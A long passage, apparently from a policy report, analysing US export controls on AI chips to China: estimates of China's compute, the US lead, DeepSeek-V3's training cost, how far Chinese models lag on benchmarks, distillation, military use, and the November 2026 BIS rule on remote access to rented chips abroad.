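Using the low and high ends of the published ranges for smuggling and rental gives a total of 3.1 million to 5.6 million. This total leaves out smuggling in 2026, new chips from Huawei's Chinese competitors such as Cambricon, and chips that Chinese subsidiaries bought abroad. But it counts some of Huawei's 2026 chips that won't be running until 2027, and some older chips that will have failed or become too slow to be worth their electricity.

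The one official figure to check this against comes from a Chinese government speech that a ChinaTalk reader pointed out. It put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. A petaflop is 10¹⁵ operations a second, so this would be about 1.6 million H100s if the government was counting 16-bit operations, or 800,000 if it was counting 8-bit ones. Chinese agencies usually count 16-bit operations, which would put the official figure close to the 1.9 million in the first two rows of the table. This gives the estimate some support, though officials may not know about all the smuggled chips.

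ChinaTalk has also estimated China's total computing power from demand, based on how much computing Chinese users and developers need and what share of the country's chips is in use at any moment. The result depends heavily on that share. ChinaTalk assumes 20 percent, within a range of 10 to 30, and each percentage point changes the total by about 186,000 H100-equivalents. This uncertainty alone amounts to several million H100-equivalents, so the method can't yet give a precise total.

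### How large the compute gap is

Published figures for the American lead range from about 2 to nearly 200, mostly because they measure different things.

| Comparison | US advantage |
|---|---|
| Nvidia's and Huawei's output of new chips, 2026 | about 25 times |
| The same, counting only Huawei chips with Chinese HBM | nearly 200 times |
| The same, measured by memory bandwidth | about 71 times |
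| Colossus 2 and Horinger | about 14 times |
| American chips outside China and all chips in China, end of 2025 | about 10 times |
| The same, with rented chips counted as China's | about 6 times |
| Power capacity of all data centers, end of 2026 | about 2.3 times |

Comparisons of new production give the highest ratios and are useful for forecasting, but they leave out the chips China already owns, smuggles or rents. Nvidia's chips are also only part of American production. Broadcom, which helps make Google's AI chips, shipped enough of them in the third quarter of 2026 to equal about 2 million H100s (Epoch AI), more than twice what Huawei is expected to make all year.

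The power comparison is lowest because it includes ordinary data centers that store files and run websites. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts 56 gigawatts of capacity in the United States and a little over 24 in China, and notes that published figures for China differ fifteenfold. Huawei's Ascend chips also do much less computing per megawatt than Nvidia's Blackwells. China's large construction program includes a $560 billion plan for information infrastructure, according to China Money Network's *China's Data Center Boom* (2026). The program will do little to narrow the gap in AI compute unless there are enough chips to fill the buildings.

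The two comparisons of installed chips are closest to what most people mean by the compute gap. American companies had sold 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025. About 19 million of these were outside China, while China had 1.9 million H100-equivalents, counting chips of all kinds. Counting the chips that Chinese companies rent outside China as China's moves about a million from the first total to the second, which cuts the ratio from 10 to 6. Both ratios somewhat overstate American companies' lead, because European, Japanese and Gulf companies own some of the 19 million.

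The gap has probably widened since then. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce about 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, more than all American companies had sold in previous years, while the identifiable additions to China's total come to about a million. If rented chips still count toward China's total, the ratio would be at least 10 by the end of 2026. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* gives a lower ratio of 6 to 7 in 2027, partly because it compares China's total only with chips installed in the United States.

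*Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS (Center for Strategic and International Studies), argues that China can match individual American training runs despite having far less computing power overall. To do so, China would have to concentrate its chips in a few places, leaving fewer for everyone else.

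## What the controls have done to Chinese AI models

American companies have roughly ten times as much AI compute as Chinese companies, yet the best Chinese models trail the best American ones by only a few months. The controls have probably added to that delay, but it is hard to tell by how much, because Chinese developers started with less money than American ones and have found several ways to get by with less compute.

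### Why the effect is hard to measure

Nobody can observe how Chinese AI would have developed without the controls, so researchers have to guess how many chips Chinese companies would have bought. Budgets would also have limited those purchases. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. In written testimony for a House committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan blamed China's shortage of compute on export controls, weak and scarce domestic chips, and a lack of capital. The first two causes overlap, because US limits on chipmaking equipment and memory are partly why domestic chips are weak and scarce.

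The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has published one of the few explicit comparisons of how the controls and lower spending affect Chinese companies' compute. It tentatively estimates that the controls raise the cost of compute for Chinese companies by about 60 percent, and it cites reports that these companies spent about a quarter as much as American companies on AI chips in 2025. Together, these differences would give American companies 6.4 times as much compute. At equal prices they would still get four times as much, so on these figures the difference in spending accounts for more of the gap than the controls do. That conclusion would be wrong if Chinese companies spent so little because they could find few chips to buy.

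The 60 percent figure also allows a rough guess at the delay. A company paying that much more gets 1.6 times less compute for the same budget. Leading developers have been multiplying the compute in their largest training runs by four or five each year, so this shortfall puts the company about four months behind. Algorithms also improve over that period, which would shorten the delay in its models' capabilities to perhaps two or three months. These figures all depend on one tentative estimate.

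Stockpiles make it hard to tell when the controls began to affect Chinese models. Chips last for years, so a model released in 2024 could run on chips that its developer bought legally in 2023. Rented chips also make the controls' effects hard to judge. If Alibaba trains a good model on Blackwells rented in Malaysia, that is evidence about the rental market but not much evidence about how companies manage with the chips they can buy at home.

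Chinese developers can also make up for some of the missing compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether they could close a tenfold gap in compute. Some of them face a gap about that large. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. A new technique narrows the gap only if it helps the poorer company more than the richer one. Inventing better algorithms probably won't narrow it, because testing them takes a lot of compute and American companies can pay more for researchers. Copying other companies' techniques works better. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several other developers released similar models within months. DeepSeek's version, R1, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, compared with a speculative estimate of 4 × 10²⁵ for o1.

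But a company that copies a rival's method is always late, because even if it understood the method on the day of release, it would need perhaps three months for a new training run. Epoch AI concludes that efficiency probably can't make up for having a tenth of the compute, though it acknowledges that the evidence is limited.

The compute used to train a single model is also a poor guide to its quality. In Epoch AI's data, training xAI's Grok 4 took an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ operations, about 120 times as many as Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, yet the two scored 147 and 145 on Epoch AI's index of model capability. Grok 4 was probably inefficient for its size, and the estimate of its compute is speculative. Still, nobody could work out how much compute a country has from model scores alone.

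### DeepSeek-V3 and the $5.6 million figure

DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, released its V3 model in December 2024 and R1, which it built on V3, a month later. DeepSeek reported a low training cost for V3 in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Investors took this as a sign that AI might need fewer chips than they had thought, and Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day.

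| Stage | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Main training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

DeepSeek trained V3 on a cluster of 2,048 H800s, and the main stage took about 54 days. These figures are plausible, though some people doubted them. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. Training usually takes about six operations per active parameter per token, so V3's 14.8 trillion training tokens required about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Over 54 days, that is about 340 trillion operations a second for each chip, or 35 percent of the H800's rated 16-bit speed. That is an ordinary rate, so DeepSeek would not have needed a secret cluster of better chips for this run.

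*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) points out that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which performed about as well as DeepSeek-V3 or worse, took 30.84 million GPU-hours to train on H100s. That is 11 times as many as V3 took. Llama uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token, also 11 times as many as V3 uses, and Meta trained it on a similar amount of text. Nearly all of the saving in GPU-hours therefore came from V3's mixture-of-experts design, which Meta could have chosen too.

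The $5.6 million excludes most of the cost of being able to train such a model. DeepSeek left out its earlier research and its experiments with designs, algorithms and data. Such experiments usually cost more than the final training run. Epoch AI reports that MiniMax and Zhipu AI use much more compute on them than on final training runs. DeepSeek also assumed that it rented its chips. Buying 2,048 of them at $30,000 each would cost about $61 million. During post-training, DeepSeek used outputs from one of its R1 models to teach V3 to reason, and the table does not include the cost of that R1 model.

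Critics of the controls cite V3 because DeepSeek used restricted hardware and still came close to the best American models. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* concludes that even very effective hardware controls can't completely stop such models from improving. Supporters quote DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, who said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued in January 2025 that V3 fitted the normal decline in training costs, and that American companies could apply the same savings to far more chips. These arguments are compatible, because a country can have enough chips to train one good model cheaply and too few to run many experiments, train much larger models or serve hundreds of millions of users.

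DeepSeek's V3 is a weak test of the current controls because it was trained on H800 chips, which BIS has restricted since October 2023. The H800 was slower than the H100 only in its links to other chips, and DeepSeek's engineers wrote software that hid nearly all of the delay. V3 is therefore strong evidence that limiting link speed in 2022 did little to stop training, but much weaker evidence about the later limits on arithmetic speed.

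### How far behind Chinese models are

The most thorough test of a recent Chinese model comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates AI models for the US government. In April, CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine sets of problems and estimated that it was about eight months behind the best American models.

CAISI treated the models like students taking an exam. Each model has an ability θ and each problem a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the problem is

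p = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ))

CAISI found the values of θ and δ that best fit the results, then converted θ to a scale on which 200 extra points triple the odds of success. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. The 460-point gap gives GPT-5.5 about 12.5 times the odds of solving a given problem, so it should solve 93 percent of the problems that DeepSeek V4 Pro has an even chance of solving.

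On the tests DeepSeek chose, the lag is about two months, but the estimate changes with the tests included. Both models get nearly everything right on competition mathematics, with V4 Pro scoring 97 percent on one exam and GPT-5.5 scoring 100. On a private test of translating programs from one language to another, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. On hacking challenges, they scored 32 and 71 percent. Developers can tune a model to well-known public tests, intentionally or not, but not to private ones.

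CAISI, like BIS, is part of the Commerce Department, so it has some interest in the answer. But it fixed its tests before seeing the results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly. *How far behind are open models?*, an independent analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a similar pattern. It estimates that open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, trail the best closed models by 8 to 10 months on private tests and 4 to 6 months on public ones. Researchers often use open-weight models to track Chinese progress because most of the leading ones are Chinese.

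Epoch AI, which uses a broader mix of tests, found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with a range of 4 to 14 months. It found an average lag of four months for open-weight models in early 2026. Stanford's 2026 AI Index put the difference between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent, according to Caixin Global (2026). This percentage can't be converted into months, and it will be small on any test that both models do well on.

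The newest figures are for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot released in October 2026. They come from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which uses a long-running index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. On December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 and the leader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. An earlier Claude model had reached Kimi's level 93 days before that date. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the model's parameters on November 4, and by this method it grows by a day every day until a better open model comes out. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind at its release, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind at its own.

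Gaps measured in points vary even more. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) noted that the model scored 55 on a separate Artificial Analysis index in October, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. By early December it was 11 to 12 points behind, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). American companies had released new models in the meantime. Measuring the gap just after a Chinese release will make it look smaller than it usually is.

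Kimi K3.1 Pro may not be the best Chinese model. Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in mid-November and said it rivaled Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, Bloomberg reported. Alibaba did not publish its parameters, so Raschka's comparison of open-weight models leaves it out.

| Measurement | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese models (Epoch AI) | 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (CAISI) | April 2026 | 8 months |
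| DeepSeek V4 Pro on DeepSeek's chosen tests (CAISI) | April 2026 | 2 months |
| Open-weight models (Epoch AI) | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Raschka) | December 3, 2026 | 3 months |

The gap is wider in hacking. In July, British and American government testers found Kimi K3 well below the best models (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). Its overall score was 32.2 percent, against an average of 76.2 percent for top American models (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). In October, open-weight models trailed by six to seven months on the hacking index in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The UK AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) then reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well on three simulated networks as Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model from June. It also reported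 that the lag in hacking had been 6 to 10 months for most of 2025 and 4 to 7 months in July 2026. Hacking scores are a poor measure of a compute shortage, though, because Moonshot deliberately reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write working attacks.

These measurements are good evidence that Chinese models are behind, but much weaker evidence about why. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, two months before the controls, and no Chinese company had anything comparable for a long time. The lag hasn't clearly grown since then, although the compute gap probably has. Nathan Lambert finds this surprising given the difference in compute, according to a summary by 4o4-ai of his *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026). He also thinks closed models tend to be more robust and useful than open ones with similar scores.

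Amazon provides a rough comparison because it can buy as many Nvidia chips as it can afford. Its Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323 on Raschka's index in December, which put it 177 days behind. It therefore trailed Kimi K3.1 Pro by about three months. Export controls don't explain Amazon's lag, and some of its causes may also apply to Chinese developers.

The published lags between American and Chinese models may understate the American lead. American companies keep some of their strongest models private, and the same lag in months means a bigger difference in ability when AI improves faster. Even so, Anthropic, which wants tighter controls, credits the controls with protecting the American lead in compute but says that Chinese developers are "not far behind" on models.

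### What Chinese developers say about shortages

The most direct statement is in DeepSeek's own paper *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), which says the model's knowledge of the world is narrower than that of Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro "due to fewer total training FLOPs", meaning fewer operations. DeepSeek planned to fix this by using more compute in the main training stage. The model also had to write longer answers to match Gemini's quality, which uses more chip time for every user.

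*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports much the same pattern a few months later. V4 Pro matched the best closed models on many reasoning tests but still trailed Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in general knowledge. Models store facts in their parameters, and bigger models take more compute to train, so a compute shortage would plausibly affect knowledge first. Reasoning depends more on later training, where a clever method can save a lot of compute. These papers are good evidence that less compute made the models weaker in one respect. The papers don't explain why DeepSeek had less compute, and a company may prefer to blame its hardware for a weakness.

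Other Chinese companies have also described a shortage of compute. In November 2025, Tencent told investors that it would spend less on equipment that year than planned because it could not get enough AI chips. This is more direct evidence of the controls' effect than anything in DeepSeek's papers, because Tencent had the money to buy more chips. At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, Justin Lin, then the technical leader of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers took up most of his team's compute, while OpenAI could devote huge amounts to research. eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* reports that Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu AI, warned that the gap with the US "may in fact be widening" because American companies have models they have not released.

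Shortages have also affected service to customers, at least for a while. When DeepSeek launched V4 in April 2026, it charged up to 12 times as much for the Pro version as for the smaller Flash version and blamed "constraints in high-end compute capacity", according to Digital Pakistan, citing Reuters. It warned that it could serve only a limited amount of traffic until Huawei's new systems shipped in volume in the second half of the year, the South China Morning Post reported. But in May, before those shipments, DeepSeek made a 75 percent discount on V4 Pro permanent. It didn't say whether its supply of chips had improved, so it is unclear whether the shortage had eased or had never been the main reason for the price.

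Even before the discount became permanent, V4 Pro cost $3.48 per million tokens of output, compared with $30 from OpenAI and $25 from Anthropic, according to Fortune (2026). Other Chinese developers raised prices and dropped subscriptions with unlimited use. Their American competitors, which have unrestricted access to Nvidia's chips, also raised prices and limited how much customers could use, so rationing by itself is weak evidence that the controls are working.

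Delayed releases are even harder to interpret. The best evidence that the controls caused a delay is DeepSeek's failed attempt to train its R2 model on Huawei chips, because a company with enough Nvidia chips would have had little reason to try. Chinese companies also released only smaller models between late July and late October 2026, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released a series of flagship models, but nobody has shown that chips were the cause. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (She Zongming, 2026), a Chinese commentary on this lull, describes widespread doubts at the time about whether Chinese models could keep up.

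Moonshot, at least, found more compute for its next flagship, Kimi K3.1 Pro. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier (2026) reports that Moonshot says the model received substantially more reinforcement learning than Kimi K3. The source of Moonshot's chips is in dispute. Stanciuc reported that a White House official has accused the company of using some illegally through Thailand.

### Distillation

A developer can save compute by training its model on the outputs of a stronger one, a technique called distillation. The developer sends the stronger model many questions, collects the answers, often with the reasoning, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Its model then learns from worked examples instead of through compute-intensive trial and error.

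Distillation is common and often uncontroversial. DeepSeek distilled its own R1 into V3, and American companies similarly make small, cheap versions of their own large models. The dispute is about using a competitor's model without permission. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' outputs to build rival models, though distillation isn't illegal in itself.

On September 8, 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. Anthropic had earlier accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models. Anthropic competes with these companies, but unlike outsiders, it can see its own traffic.

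In November, Reuters examined more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents and found that distillation had spread from academic research into commercial development, according to International Business Times' *China Turns To American AI To Train Its Own Models* (2026). Some companies were writing software to automate distillation, and specialist workers prepared the outputs for training. This evidence comes from Chinese sources, so it doesn't depend on American accusations.

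In talks with the United States in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters. Moonshot says that Kimi K3's gains came from its own changes to the model's design, including a new training algorithm and a more efficient way of handling long texts. She Zongming argues that Kimi K3.1 Pro proves this, because Moonshot improved the model after American companies had tightened their defenses. But that doesn't rule out distillation. Moonshot built K3.1 Pro on the same base as K3 and improved it mainly in post-training, where distilled data would help. The extra reinforcement learning could also explain the gains, and the public evidence doesn't show how much either contributed.

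Epoch AI's estimates suggest that distillation explains a good deal but can't explain everything. DeepSeek distilled R1 into a smaller Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, which scored 94 percent on a mathematics test, against R1's 97, and 62 percent on a set of hard science questions, against R1's 72. A version with 1.5 billion parameters scored 84 and 34 percent. About 4 billion tokens of R1's output are enough for this kind of training, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude. Epoch AI guesses that distillation can cut the compute a developer needs severalfold, though probably not tenfold. Distilled models may also do better on familiar tests than in general use, which would fit CAISI's results for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

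One unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington saw distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The second view fits Epoch AI's estimates better.

If distillation does save several times the compute, compute could still matter even though the lag is short. Chinese companies would be relying indirectly on the American chips that American companies used to train the original models. Developers would have used distillation even without the controls because it is cheap, but a shortage of chips gives them more reason to use it.

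### Military use

BIS justified the first controls mainly as a way to hold back the Chinese military, but the public evidence is weakest on whether they have done so. Much of that evidence comes from procurement notices, in which military units describe what they want to buy or have bought, and these notices don't include secret programs.

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) identified 97 AI chips in Chinese military purchasing records from 2020, before the controls. American companies, including Nvidia and Intel, had designed nearly all of them (*Silicon Twist*, 2022). In a later study, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), CSET examined 2,857 notices of AI-related defense contracts from 2023 and 2024. Many of the winners were private companies and civilian universities without obvious military ties. This supports the US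 government's claim that sellers can't easily separate civilian buyers from military ones, but it isn't evidence that the controls have weakened the military.

Records from after 2022 show that some restricted chips still get through. In October 2025 Reuters reported on 35 patent applications from the previous two years in which researchers at military and defense-linked universities referred to using Nvidia's A100. Fifteen mentioned Huawei's Ascend chips. Reuters could not tell whether the universities had bought the A100s before the ban. C4ADS found purchases of 56 restricted chips, which are better evidence of leakage because they came well after the rules. Both numbers are small, which could mean that the controls have made chips scarce for the military or that most purchases are secret.

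Reuters also found about a dozen military tenders from 2025 that mentioned DeepSeek's models, and one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. The military can download these models for free, and running one takes far fewer chips than training it. At one byte each, DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion parameters take up 671 gigabytes, which fits in the 768 gigabytes of memory on a single server with eight H20s. Export controls are unlikely to keep a large army from getting a few such servers.

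The controls could still limit military work that needs thousands of chips at once, such as simulating weapons or analyzing surveillance video from a whole country. None of these studies measures that work or identifies a Chinese weapon that was late or performed worse for lack of chips. For the language models in the tenders, the military effect depends mostly on how much the controls slow civilian developers. If they delay DeepSeek's next model by three months, the army gets it three months later.

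## The November 2026 rule on remote access

On November 16, 2026, BIS filed an interim final rule aimed at foreign data centers that rent AI chips to Chinese companies. It took effect three days later. Suppliers now need a license to deliver advanced AI chips to a data center abroad if they know it will provide large amounts of compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, such as Russia or Iran. They also need a license for most deliveries to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the data center's customers are.

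The rule uses "super intelligence" where earlier ones used "artificial intelligence", because of an executive order on terminology.

### A control on chips, not on cloud services

The new section of the regulations, 15 CFR 744.24, is an end-use control on the chips themselves. A server maker that sells to a Malaysian operator needs a license if it knows the operator will use the servers for a large Chinese customer. The Chinese customer normally needs no license to log in. BIS did not declare that renting out a chip is an export, and it kept much of its position since 2009 that a cloud provider ships its customer nothing that the EAR cover.

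This approach let the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) act while the Remote Access Security Act was stalled in the Senate, because BIS already had power over the chips and over changes in their use abroad. BIS calls the new control a "logical extension" of the license requirement for chips supplied to Chinese-headquartered companies. That requirement depends on who receives the chips, as *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026) explains, while the new one depends on what the chips are used for. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* concludes that the new rule narrows the old position on cloud services but does not entirely overturn it.

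The control covers AI chips under 3A090, computers containing them under 4A090, and related software and technology. Morrison Foerster notes that it leaves out HBM sold separately. It also leaves out the H20, which is just below the 3A090 thresholds even though it is good at inference.

### What triggers the license requirement

A server maker that gets an order from a data center in Norway, for example, has to find out who will use the servers and how much compute those users will get.

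The customer test covers foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. ByteDance gained access to more than 2,000 B200s in Norway through Spring, a Singapore subsidiary that signed a deal with the British cloud company Nscale (Morales, 2026, *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips*). Spring's use counts because its ultimate parent is Chinese. Use through a reseller also counts, because the rule covers both direct and indirect access.

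The restriction depends on where the customer is headquartered and applies to data centers anywhere outside the United States. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, wrongly describes the restricted data centers as being in the embargoed countries.

A supplier needs a license only if it knows of the restricted use or is aware that it is highly probable. BIS expects chip exporters and data centers to do "robust due diligence" on their customers, including their indirect ownership. Data centers that serve companies from the listed countries must identify their end users, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press report. A supplier could hardly claim ignorance of a tenant that had reserved a whole building, though it could more plausibly claim not to know about a Chinese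 user hidden behind two or three resellers.

The license requirement applies once the Chinese customers' access exceeds 12 million aggregate TPP, at one data center or across "linked" ones. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centers as facilities that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A digital connection can be enough to link them.

The usual 25 percent threshold for American content in foreign-made goods does not apply, so a foreign-made server containing an American chip is still subject to the license requirement, however small the chip's share of the server's value.

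### How much computing the threshold allows

The table shows how many chips of one type an operator could provide to Chinese customers without crossing the limit. The last column is that number multiplied by the memory bandwidth of one chip.

| Chip | TPP | Most chips within the limit | Combined memory bandwidth (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (80 GB) | 4,992 | 2,403 | 4,900 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 757 | 2,536 |
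| H200 | 15,832 | 757 | 3,634 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 333 | 2,664 |

A 758th H100 takes the total to 12,000,656. Renting 757 H100s all year would cost about $13 million at $2 an hour each, the price DeepSeek assumed for its H800s. Many start-ups and university laboratories spend less than that and will never reach the limit.

Dividing the TPP by 16, the bit length typical of training, gives the chips a rated speed of 750,000 trillion (7.5 × 10¹⁷) operations a second. If they sustain 40 percent of that speed, they perform about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second and could complete a training run of about 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations in a year.

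At that rate, training the 70-billion-parameter model described earlier, which needs about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, would take eight months. DeepSeek-V3 took 2.79 million GPU-hours on H800s, which have the same TPP as H100s, so 757 of either chip could train it in about five months. A run of 10²⁶ operations would take more than ten years. Training with 8-bit numbers could shorten these times, since the chips process them twice as fast.

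BIS says the rule prevents the use of chips at a level that "can be used for training or running of advanced SI models". The limit does rule out training runs close in size to the largest current ones. But a developer that can wait five months could still train a model like DeepSeek-V3, which was among the best in the world at the end of 2024. Better algorithms will also let developers do more with the same 12 million TPP each year.

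The limit is a weaker restriction on inference, because TPP does not measure memory bandwidth. An operator that fills its allowance with A100s, a chip from 2020, gets nearly twice the memory bandwidth it would get from H100s. It would need three times as many chips and more electricity, but the older chips could be the better choice for inference.

The rentals that have attracted attention are all far above the limit.

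| Rental | Chips | Multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance in Norway | over 2,000 B200s | 6 |
| INF Tech in Jakarta | about 2,300 Blackwells | 7 |
| Tencent in Japan | 15,000 B200s | 45 |
| ByteDance in Malaysia | 36,000 B200s | 108 |

It is unclear whether operators must add together the computing power they rent to different customers, which could matter a lot to smaller operators. BIS's introduction to the rule refers to computing power for "an entity", while Morrison Foerster's account refers to companies in the plural. If operators have to add up all their Chinese customers, renting 100 H100s to each of ten start-ups would require a license, even though renting to any one of them alone would not. Cautious operators will probably assume they have to combine customers.

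Customers might also split their rentals among operators. A Chinese company could rent 750 H100s from each of ten unrelated operators, for a total of 7,500. Slow connections between the sites would make it hard to use all the chips for one training run, but the company could run ten experiments at once or serve users from every site. If the customer's own software connected the sites, they might count as linked, but each operator would know only about its own 750 chips. Morrison Foerster names the threshold and the method of aggregation as key issues for companies to raise in public comments, which are due by January 19, 2027.

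### New customers and existing rentals

Operators as well as suppliers can need a license. If a data center operator in Jakarta bought its chips to serve Indonesian banks and later wants to rent 1,000 H100s to Alibaba, it needs a license first. The change in use counts as an in-country transfer even though the chips have not moved. This applies even if the operator bought the chips secondhand and had no part in the original export.

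Rentals that began before the rule are harder to fit into this system, because nobody is exporting the chips or changing their use. BIS gave operators that want to continue these rentals 90 days from November 19, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. Those that continue without one will "face future export restrictions". That wording suggests that BIS was unsure it could punish an operator for continuing an existing contract, and chose to threaten its future supply of chips instead. The threat is serious for an operator that plans to keep buying from Nvidia.

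Some operators depend heavily on one Chinese customer. Spring, the ByteDance subsidiary, provided 73 percent of Nscale's revenue in 2025, according to Morales. An operator in that position has to apply for a license, persuade the customer to cut its use to 333 B200s, or find another customer for the chips.

BIS will review the applications case by case, which is more lenient than its policy on sales. An application to sell B200s to a ByteDance subsidiary in Malaysia faces a presumption of denial, but an application to rent ByteDance the same chips in the same building does not. The government could therefore let many existing rentals continue. The rule's effect will depend largely on how BIS decides these applications, and BIS normally keeps licensing records confidential.

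Shipments already on their way when the rule took effect have a separate 30-day grace period, subject to conditions.

### The dispute over past rentals

The rule also addresses whether earlier data center projects that gave Chinese companies remote access were legal. Morrison Foerster calls its statements on this "significant but contestable". Large sums could depend on them, because BIS can impose civil penalties even for unintentional violations.

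BIS's advisory opinions of 2009 and 2014 give operators a good defense. The new rule also supports that defense, because BIS would have had less need for it if existing controls had already covered these rentals.

BIS has stronger grounds if the chips reached the data center improperly, for example because a supplier lied about the buyer or the operator's parent company was Chinese. *BIS clarifies export licensing requirement for advanced computing items* explains that BIS's May 2026 assurance about chips already installed covered only operators whose activities were otherwise consistent with the EAR. An operator might not be able to rely on that assurance if BIS now considers its past rentals unlawful.

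### The exception for recommendation systems

The license requirement for data centers does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", such as those that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show each user. BIS says these systems do not pose the same threat to national security.

The exception could matter most to ByteDance, whose TikTok app relies on recommending videos. ByteDance also develops large language models, and the same GPUs can be used for both. An operator that wants to rely on the exception would therefore need to know what its customer is running. Checking a contract would not be enough, because a company could describe a cluster as serving recommendations and use it to train models overnight. Cloud providers usually avoid looking inside their customers' programs, and customers with valuable models have good reason to object if they do.

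### Licenses for five countries

Under the second main part of the rule, BIS now requires a license to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries, because it sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" there. The 12 million TPP limit applies only to the data center control, so a supplier would need a license to send a Malaysian bank a single server with eight H100s for the bank's own use, unless a license exception applied.

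Companies headquartered in the United States, and their subsidiaries, are exempt if suppliers meet reporting requirements. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes the reports as monthly. The exemption lets American hyperscalers get new chips without waiting for BIS, which gives them an advantage over local operators in the five countries. But the exemption covers only the destination requirement. An American cloud company that wants to use new chips in Johor for ByteDance still needs a license if ByteDance's use exceeds the limit.

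The Commerce Secretary can add to the five countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. BIS also says it will watch for governments that tolerate evasion. It lists possible consequences for those countries, including restrictions on their exports to the United States, new license requirements for chips and a lower status in the export control system. It could also put the companies involved on the Entity List.

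The country requirement addresses smuggling as well as rental. Before November, a shell company in Malaysia could usually buy servers without any American official seeing the order. BIS can now examine the buyer before the chips ship, which is much easier than finding the chips afterward.

The destination requirement also affects chip design. If a chip's designer is in a country where AI chip imports require a US license, the new rule removes some of the ways a factory can show that an advanced chip is not a restricted data center chip. A design company in Singapore may therefore find it harder to get an advanced chip made at TSMC, even if the chip is unrelated to AI.

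### What the rule leaves out

The rule's largest omission is data centers in the United States. Nobody exports the chips in them, so BIS has no transaction for which it can require the new license. ByteDance can rent as many Blackwells in Virginia as an operator will provide, but it needs a licensed supplier or operator to rent more than 333 B200s in Norway.

The next table shows how the rule applies to some typical cases. In each case, no license exception applies, the customer is not running a recommendation system, and the operator has no other Chinese customers.

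| Arrangement | License needed? |
|---|---|
| A Malaysian operator buys 36,000 B200s to rent to ByteDance | Yes, because of both the customer and the country |
| An operator in Norway buys 2,000 B200s to rent to ByteDance | Yes, because of the customer |
| A Japanese operator buys 300 B200s to rent to a Chinese start-up | No |
| A Malaysian bank buys eight H100s for itself | Yes, because of the country |
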